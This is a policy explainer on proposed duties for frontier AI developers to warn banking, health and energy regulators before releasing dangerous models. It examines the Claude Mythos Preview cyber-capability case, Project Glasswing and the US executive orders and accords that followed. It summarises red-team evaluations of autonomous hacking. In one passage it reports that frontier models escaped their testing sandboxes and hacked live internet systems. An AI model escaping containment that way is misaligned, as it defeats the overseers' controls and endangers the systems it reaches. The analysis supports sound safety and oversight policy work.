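# Duties to Warn Sector Regulators Before Frontier AI Releases

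## What a duty to warn would be

An early warning duty for artificial intelligence legally requires the developer of a frontier model to tell a named public authority about a dangerous capability before releasing the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and its developer is the company that trains it and decides who may use it. Suppose a developer's tests show that an unreleased model can break into the software banks use to make payments. No bank has lost any money yet. The developer could tell the central bank, the banking supervisor, the national cyber agency or the firm that wrote the software, and it could do so months ahead or on the morning of the release. An early warning duty would specify whom it must tell and when.

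Specialists call an ability of this kind dual-use because it can be used both to protect and to do serious harm. A model that finds flaws in payment software, for example, is as useful to a thief as to a bank trying to fix them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) sets out one of the most detailed designs for handling such discoveries, drawing on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia. The paper addresses the United States and relies partly on an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Its legal basis is out of date, but the structure it proposes does not depend on that basis.

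### How a developer finds out

Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, sometimes during training. In an evaluation, testers give the model tasks with a known standard of success. For the banking case, they might build a copy of a payment system on isolated computers (a sandbox), give the model the tools a human intruder would use, and record how often it gets in and how much help it needs. In red-teaming, which is less structured, experts in a field such as network security or virology try any method they can think of to get harmful help from the model. A developer's own staff do much of this work, but developers also bring in outside evaluators, and some governments have their own testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

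In an early example from 2023, OpenAI gave the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, access to GPT-4 before its public release, as *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) recounts. The team also tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude. It concluded that the versions of GPT-4 and Claude it saw lacked the dangerous capabilities it was looking for, which left open what a developer should do when a test does find them. That question is no longer hypothetical, because the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury judged in a joint statement in 2026 that current frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber operations, and work faster and more cheaply.

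A test result, especially a negative one, is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that fails to break into the copied payment system may succeed a month later with better instructions or tools, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that new capabilities can go unnoticed for some time. Their interviewees also complained that an evaluation built for one company's model does not always work for another's. A banking supervisor warned by two developers might be unable to tell which model was more dangerous.

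### The five parts of the duty

A law creating the duty would have to specify who must warn, what triggers the warning, who receives it, how long before release it must arrive, and what the recipient may then do.

A duty to warn would most naturally bind the developer, which has both the model and the test results before anyone else. Contracted testers and government evaluators can also discover a capability, as can independent researchers after release. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo to Congress, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) proposed legally requiring a few large companies to report and letting everyone else report voluntarily. They expected most early reports to come from five to ten firms.

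The trigger is the fact that makes notice due. It might be a test result, the amount of computing power used in training, or a planned release. In the banking case, a trigger based on test results would require notice on the day the model got into the copied payment system, while one based on release would not require it until the company had set a date. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, wants developers to share information even earlier, as soon as they identify a precursor to a dangerous capability. A plausible precursor is a model's ability to spot flaws in payment software that it cannot yet exploit. Whatever trigger a sector uses, it has to be clear. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Under a vague definition, companies that fear liability for silence could send the authorities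 too many reports, while companies that doubt whether the law protects a particular report could withhold it.

The warning could go to a sector regulator, a public authority that supervises one part of the economy, such as banking, medicines or electricity. It could also go to a central office that sorts the warnings and passes each to the authorities concerned. O'Brien and colleagues chose the central office, which they call the coordinator. It would pass warnings to "defenders", a group that includes government agencies responsible for a particular risk, AI companies, and private bodies such as cyber defence teams.

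Timing is hard to legislate for, because a rule requiring notice thirty days before release would not guarantee defenders thirty days to prepare. Defenders need lead time, the time between the warning and the moment when hostile users can get the capability, and the release date is only a rough guide to when that moment will come. According to O'Brien and colleagues, defenders have time as long as hostile actors either do not know that the capability exists or cannot get hold of a system that has it. Lead time can end well before the planned release if a thief steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a rival developer's model reaches the same level. It can also continue after a restricted release to a handful of organisations.

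A bare duty to warn gives the recipient only information. To act on it, the authority must rely on powers it already holds or on the developer's cooperation. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario close to the banking one. A developer finds partway through a training run that its model can detect and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure on its own. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency. CISA's staff verify the result and escalate it to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then work with the developer, using the model to find flaws across several sectors so that their owners can patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a comparable model and attacks, to little effect. The defence succeeds in large part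 because there was a year to prepare. If the developer had discovered the capability a week before a general release, the same chain of reports would have achieved much less.

### Four arrangements that resemble it

Incident reporting starts after something has gone wrong. If criminals use the model to empty accounts, the bank reports the theft to its supervisor, and the developer may also have to report the misuse to a government. The Transportation Security Administration has required US pipeline operators to report cyber incidents since 2021, in response to a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company that disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Critical Infrastructure*). Kraprayoon and colleagues think such reports are valuable, but point out that a warning about a capability, unlike an incident report, can prevent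 the worst incidents. Warnings and incident reports can now overlap, because an incident can come before the release. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported that frontier models had escaped their testing sandboxes and hacked live systems on the internet.

Vulnerability disclosure deals with individual flaws. A researcher who finds one tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after the maker has written a patch. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes the practice as a way for firms, governments and researchers to disclose and patch flaws safely, and O'Brien and colleagues loosely modelled their own scheme on it. A duty to warn would instead concern the model's capability, which remains after a flaw is patched. A developer could fully comply with vulnerability disclosure by telling the software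 firm about every flaw its model has found in the payment system, but the banking supervisor might still not know that a model able to find a hundred more will be on sale next month.

Researchers have proposed a similar practice for flaws in AI systems, such as a trick that gets round a model's safeguards. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends a centre that would receive reports of these flaws and send them to the companies that can fix them. A dangerous capability need not be a flaw in this sense, since a model that breaks into a payment system may be working as its developer intended.

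Early access lets an organisation use the model itself before the public can, usually to strengthen its defences. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is the leading case. A bank with access can use the model to search its own systems for vulnerabilities, which a letter to its supervisor would not enable it to do. But access helps only the partners the developer selects, and Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, has called for public rules on who is eligible. A developer can grant access or notify a regulator without doing the other. If it gives access to six large banks and tells nobody else, the supervisor cannot alert the hundreds of smaller ones.

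Developers have most reason to worry about a requirement to get approval before release. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until the medicines regulator agrees, and the regulator can refuse. Under an early warning duty, the AI developer keeps the decision. It tells the banking supervisor what the model can do, waits out any notice period, and may then release the model even if the supervisor would prefer that it didn't. Kraprayoon and colleagues state that their plan places no restrictions on how companies conduct their activities. The distinction between warning and approval is clear in law but somewhat less clear in practice, because a warning could well give a government reason to use other powers or seek new ones. The government responses that O'Brien and colleagues list include compelling a developer to guard its model better and passing legislation to create an oversight body,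 both of which would need legal authority beyond the duty to warn.

### Who supervises banks, hospitals and power grids

A developer that must warn a sector regulator needs to know which one. Most countries have several regulators for each sector, and how they divide responsibilities varies from place to place.

| Sector | US lead agency | Main US regulators | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Treasury | Federal Reserve, other federal banking agencies, Securities and Exchange Commission | Bank of England, Prudential Regulation Authority, FCA | European Central Bank for the largest euro-area banks; national authorities for the rest |
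| Health | Department of Health and Human Services | Food and Drug Administration for medicines and devices; federal and state bodies for hospitals | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency; Care Quality Commission for hospitals in England | European Medicines Agency with national medicines authorities; national bodies for hospitals |
| Electricity | Department of Energy | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, state utility commissions | Ofgem in Great Britain | National energy regulators |

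The column of lead agencies reflects a system particular to the United States. The federal government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors and assigns each a "sector risk management agency". The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, leads or co-leads ten of the sector councils. A lead agency is not necessarily a regulator. The U.S. Code's section on *Sector Risk Management Agencies* requires it to give specialist expertise to the owners and operators in its sector and to support the sector's programmes, and the Congressional Research Service describes these partnerships as voluntary and generally non-regulatory. For example, Homeland Security leads the nuclear sector, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes and enforces the safety rules and oversees the protection of plants against deliberate attack. A developer with a warning about banks would similarly have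 to choose between the Treasury, which coordinates the sector, and the Federal Reserve and other agencies that regulate it.

AI is not among the 16 sectors and so has no lead agency. In August 2026, as Johnson reported, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding it and putting CISA in charge of its cyber risks. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expected that naming a lead for AI security would start a turf war. CISA's position was also uncertain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found the agency missing from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force, and experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Even less is in place for biological risks than for cyber risks. According to an article in War on the Rocks, government and industry have no ready-made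 mechanism for sharing information about biological risks from AI. A developer whose model could help to design a pathogen would therefore have no existing channel for a warning.

Even the right authority may be unable to demand anything from an AI developer, because most sector regulators have power only over the banks, hospitals or utilities in their charge. For example, in their joint statement, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury ask regulated firms to make sure their boards understand frontier AI, to fix vulnerabilities faster and to manage the risks that come through their suppliers. They ask nothing of the companies that build the models, and they introduce no new expectations even for the regulated firms.

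Under the UK's regime for critical third parties, the three financial regulators jointly oversee suppliers, including technology companies, whose failure could hit many financial firms at once. The EU has comparable rules in its Digital Operational Resilience Act. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, counted nine UK designations by November 2026. Google and Microsoft are on the list through their cloud businesses, but no stand-alone AI developer is. Oversight covers only the specific services that the financial system relies on, so the Bank of England has a say in the resilience of Google's cloud but no obvious say in when Google releases a model.

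A clause that the British government added to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026 would reach further. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical commentary, a developer anywhere in the world could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model, and ministers could then inspect it, require tests and impose sanctions. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the narrower purpose of understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and stopping them from recurring, with the detail left to secondary legislation. On Smith's account, the government's power over a developer still depends on a British operator using its model, although a model that can break into payment software is just as dangerous to a bank that has never bought anything from the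 developer.

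## How regulators learned of Claude Mythos Preview

By March 2026 Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model much like the one in the banking example. It could find and exploit flaws in software that banks, hospitals and power companies all run. No sector-specific duty required Anthropic to tell their regulators, so Anthropic decided which officials to tell, and those officials decided whom to tell next. Some authorities learned of the model weeks before the launch, but there is no public sign that anyone told some others.

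### What Anthropic found and whom it told first

On 7 April, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had used the model over several weeks to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn ordinary user access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human steering.

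Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) pointed out that none of the published examples concerned a bank specifically. The closest was a browser exploit that would let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Mythos worried bank supervisors because banks depend on the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else. A duty to warn triggered only when a model broke into payment software might not have covered Mythos.

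The first known warnings went to senior US officials at least a month before 10 April, according to Fortune (2026), citing Axios. The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, when Fortune reported on a leaked draft blog post. In the draft, Anthropic called the model "far ahead" of any other in cyber capabilities and proposed sharing its test results to help defenders prepare. On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately telling top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 much more likely.

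About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security firms about the security of their models and how to respond to attacks. Varghese (2026) relayed this from CNBC in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* links Vance's growing concern to a White House briefing on Mythos. An Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department. The briefings are not public, so it is unclear whether Anthropic mentioned particular sectors.

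### The bank meeting of 7 April

On Tuesday 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The same day Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met bank chief executives at the Treasury in Washington. They had arranged the meeting at short notice, and many of the executives were already in town for an industry gathering. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs came, but Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. Regulators class all six banks as systemically important.

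News of the meeting came out two days later. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed it in a television interview, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported. Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic mentioned no such agreement in its announcement, and said only that a wider release of models this capable has to wait for better safeguards. It is therefore unclear how far Anthropic restricted the release by its own choice, so the episode is weaker evidence that developers will show restraint unprompted.

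*A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, criticises the meeting for producing no rules, written record or public statement. The executives left with a serious warning but no indication of what their supervisors expected them to do about it or what legal exposure it created. The commentary recommends that the financial regulators and CISA issue joint guidance on when to call such a meeting and who must attend. Required attendees would include large energy and healthcare organisations, and everyone present would receive a written summary.

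The banks responded quickly. Wall Street firms had started testing Mythos internally by 13 April, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026). JPMorgan had a head start because it was one of Anthropic's launch partners.

### What British officials knew

The British government had its own evidence about Mythos Preview from its AI Security Institute. The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that the institute had early access to the model, though the date it received access is not public. The institute published its results in April as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

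The institute ran two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation, and a real attack requires dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It finished the attack in three of them and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished the attack.

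The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once inside. It did not know how the model would perform against well-defended ones. The model also failed on "Cooling Tower", a second simulation built around industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never properly tried the industrial part.

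That reassurance no longer held a month later, when the AI Security Institute retested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version finished the corporate attack, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* dates the results to mid-May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, as many as Mythos Preview had in April. For an electricity or water regulator, the "Cooling Tower" result was probably the most relevant of the spring. It came from an update to an existing model, so a duty triggered only by a new model's first release would not have covered it.

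Britain's financial regulators seem to have started later. According to ARY News' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic's latest AI model*, the Financial Times reported on 12 April that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre and would brief banks, insurers and exchanges within a fortnight. No public account shows that the three bodies knew about the model's abilities before 7 April, even though another part of the government had early access to it. There is no public record of whether the AI Security Institute told them anything.

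The briefing took place through an existing body, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. Its members include the chief executives of the eight largest UK banks, the regulators and the cyber centre, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. The group met on 22 April, 15 days after the launch, and declared the industry "prepared", as Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported. The next day, Davidson's *BoE Pushes Banks To Combat Anthropic Mythos-Type AI Risk* (2026) reported that the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance were urging banks and insurers to use AI to strengthen their defences.

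The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury followed with a joint statement on 15 May (CMS, *AI and Cyber Risk*, 2026), asking firms to fix vulnerabilities faster. At the end of May, *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the Bank of England and the FCA were not looking to regulate AI in finance.

### Project Glasswing

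Anthropic's main response to its findings was Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. The named launch partners were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and one bank, JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

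Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The partners were to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks and carry out simulated break-ins. Anthropic asked them to share what they learned with one another where possible, and promised a public report within 90 days. None of these terms required partners to tell their regulators what they found.

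Anthropic reported in its interim *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026 that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Most partners have published little about their own systems, so it is impossible to say how many of the ten thousand they have repaired.

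Progress is easier to follow in open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The May figures for reports and patches come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted on the security site Openwall (2026). The November figures come from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The totals cover flaws of all severities and include some that other Claude models found.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
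|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers, who are often volunteers, had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Someone has to confirm that each suspected flaw is real, write it up, and design and release a repair. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Businesses repairing their own code moved much faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

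Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck thinks Anthropic has oversold the results. In September, his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes and more than 1,600 duplicates in Anthropic's item-by-item ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 fixes. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November and found that 19 described no vulnerability. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security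 writer Bruce Schneier found it odd that so few flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. The danger may have been smaller than the launch suggested, or the early warning may have worked. The patching figures are firmer evidence. Seven months after the launch, most of the reported open-source flaws had no known patch, even by Anthropic's own count. A few weeks' notice to a regulator is therefore unlikely to be enough for its sector to make itself safe.

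### CISA and the regulators of health, energy and water

CISA should have been central to the response, because operators of critical infrastructure look to it for threat information and advice on what to fix first. Anthropic says it briefed the agency. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that CISA still could not use the model two weeks after the launch, although the National Security Agency could. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly testing it too, and the Treasury was still negotiating for access.

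CISA did not get full access to Mythos Preview until June, as Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported, and even then the White House had not given it clear instructions on how to use the model. The reason for the delay is unclear. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff since President Trump returned to office, and Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) found that it had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025.

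Neither Anthropic's announcements nor the main press accounts of the briefings name a health, energy or water regulator. Officials may have told some of them privately, since even the bank meeting stayed out of the news for two days. Operators in these sectors mostly had to wait. On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries and acknowledged that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented in the first group.

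The new places went mainly to large organisations and software suppliers. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Rationing access this way is sensible because one repair by a big supplier protects all its customers, but it excludes a small-town water company. Two days later Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, told a congressional subcommittee that small and under-resourced operators in water, energy and healthcare were especially exposed. Meserole (2026) argued in *The AI Security Landscape* that attackers who once thought such targets not worth the effort would reconsider as AI automated more of the work. A regulator or trade association may be the only realistic source of a warning for these operators.

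### What a duty might have changed

Voluntary warnings worked fairly well for the largest American banks. Anthropic went to the government weeks before the launch, while it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. The bank executives heard from their most senior regulators on the day of the announcement, and the restricted release gave them time to act.

Much of this depended on Anthropic, which decided how early to speak, which companies could use the model and which sectors came first. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune he was most struck by the reliance on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". Another developer might have said less or sold the model to the general public. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release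 them without safeguards against misuse.

A legal duty to warn would have helped most where nobody seems to have passed the news on. If the law had named the Bank of England or the energy regulators as recipients, they would not have had to rely on another part of government or on the press. It is much less clear that a duty would have helped CISA, which received a briefing and then spent two months without the model. Senior US officials apparently knew about Mythos several weeks before Bessent and Powell called in the banks. If nobody had privately warned the banks earlier, most of that delay happened inside the government after the developer had told officials, and a duty that binds only developers would not prevent it.

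Meserole's testimony also raises the possibility that regulators could have prepared without any notice. He argued that Mythos's abilities followed a trend visible for almost two years. For example, researchers had forecast in early 2025 that the best models would score 87% on a standard software engineering test by early 2026, and Mythos scored 93%. The members of Meserole's organization have an interest in avoiding new rules, but the forecast was fairly accurate. Still, a bank supervisor could not have worked out from the trend which month to call a meeting.

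### Later releases

The US government treated Anthropic's next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, differently, using export controls to block them in June. This involved no warning to sector regulators. By October Anthropic had turned its selective access into a standing scheme. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including future ones, and the Glasswing partners have moved into the specialised level. The scheme makes it easier for a hospital group or a utility to ask for help, but Anthropic's description does not mention notifying regulators.

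OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in late summer and said that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released* reports that the company had strengthened its protections against harmful use and planned to subsidise defenders' access to its cyber capabilities. The FCA published an alert about frontier AI the day before the release, and Australian regulators had issued one the previous week. No public source says that OpenAI had told these regulators about the release, though the timing might suggest it, and both alerts dealt with frontier AI in general. In the same period Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bankers as chair of the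 Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. He warned that many jurisdictions still had no protocols for managing the release of advanced models.

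## What developers must already tell governments

When Anthropic briefed officials in Washington about Mythos Preview in March 2026, two laws already required large developers to give governments some information about their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) had applied since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act had applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Neither required Anthropic to tell a bank supervisor or an energy regulator what the model could do. The White House has since added an executive order, a framework for testing models and an accord with six companies, and New York has a law that takes effect in January 2027. Whether any of these would warn a sector regulator in time depends on whether it binds the developer, what triggers it, who receives the information and when.

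### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos launch. It instructs federal agencies and puts no duty on developers. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the companies. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark. If the model qualifies, the developer could give the government access to it for up to 30 days and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get it early.

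Under the order, those 30 days run up to the date when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", and the order does not mention the public at this point. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* give the same endpoint. Latham & Watkins adds that the order never defines "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, written for American universities, and a Chinese business news report, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), say instead that the period runs up to public release, which the text of the order does not support.

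The difference matters for a release like that of Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced its partners on 7 April and had no plans for general availability. Under the order's wording, the government would have had the model by 8 March if it received a full 30 days of access. If the period ran up to public release instead, it would never have started, although dozens of companies were already using the model. The order's wording is therefore better for defenders, since officials see the model before anyone else outside the company and the public release comes later. The developer decides how much later, because the order sets no interval between the partners' access and everyone else's.

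"Up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so a developer that handed over a model the day before its partners received it would comply with the order. According to EDUCAUSE, an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and industry representatives objected that a review that long would delay their products.

The order goes further than a duty to warn because officials get the model itself and can test it against systems they care about. But it is also narrower, because only cyber capabilities count towards the designation. A model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be designated, and a health regulator could expect nothing under the order.

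The Treasury has an unusually large role for a finance ministry. It is listed first among the agencies designing the framework, and it also leads a second project, an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that the order called for within 30 days. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities so that organisations do not scan the same code, then confirm the flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse might relieve the overloaded maintainers who received Anthropic's reports in the spring, but like vulnerability disclosure, it deals with individual flaws and not with a model's capability.

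The order gives the Treasury a role but does not require officials to warn banking regulators. The Treasury is the lead agency for finance, and one federal bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is a bureau within it. But the order does not name that office, the Federal Reserve or any health or energy regulator. It allows for "other agencies, as appropriate", so officials may bring in a regulator but do not have to. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A small bank could therefore, in principle, be using a model that its supervisor has heard nothing about.

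The order also bars reading any of this as authority to require a licence or approval before release. There is a separate dispute over whether the government has acted as if such a requirement existed anyway.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Two days later, the White House announced that the voluntary framework was final, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use in testing or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to read the framework. 高 reports that attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the text may not have been final.

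The White House confirmed that it would share the details only with the companies at the meeting. It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then a coalition from the left and the right was calling for publication. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had shown the rules to big companies and largely left out open-source developers.

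The framework may tell officials to pass findings on to sector regulators, but its contents are secret. Even if it does, regulators outside the process cannot plan around it, because they do not know what to expect or when. It is also unclear whom they would ask. 高 found that the White House had put no single department or official in charge of dealing with the companies. The national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together.

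Two people at the August meeting told reporters that Trump's advisers did not intend, for now, to ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The executive order makes no such exception. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them or restrict them to trusted partners, so defenders can prepare only before publication. An early warning would therefore be worth more for these models than for any others.

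### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

An older arrangement gives the government early access to models, though no order requires it. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test major new models before and after their public release. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, looking at cyber, biological and software engineering abilities. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

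The agreements are voluntary, and the planned release of an important model triggers the testing. Unlike the framework under the executive order, they have never been limited to cyber capabilities, so CAISI is the federal body most likely to learn early that a model is dangerous in biology. But it has no power over banks or hospitals and would have to alert an agency that does. In November 2024 the institute set up a task force for this sort of exchange, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. These are security agencies, lead agencies and research bodies, and the founding members did not include the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission or the banking regulators.

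CAISI's position looks weaker under the newer arrangements. The executive order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in designing the framework, and the NSA decides which models are covered.

### The White House Accord and the task force

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an external auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole arrangement.

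Every report in this scheme stays inside the company or goes to its auditor. A company whose new controls revealed that a model can break into payment systems could tell its board but no government official, and still comply. The accord creates no regulatory requirements either. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim for the board committee to have held a first compliance review by the January date. None of these commitments requires the companies to notify a regulator, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.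 The audits could still help later, because a regulator that did receive a warning would have some reason to trust the tests behind it.

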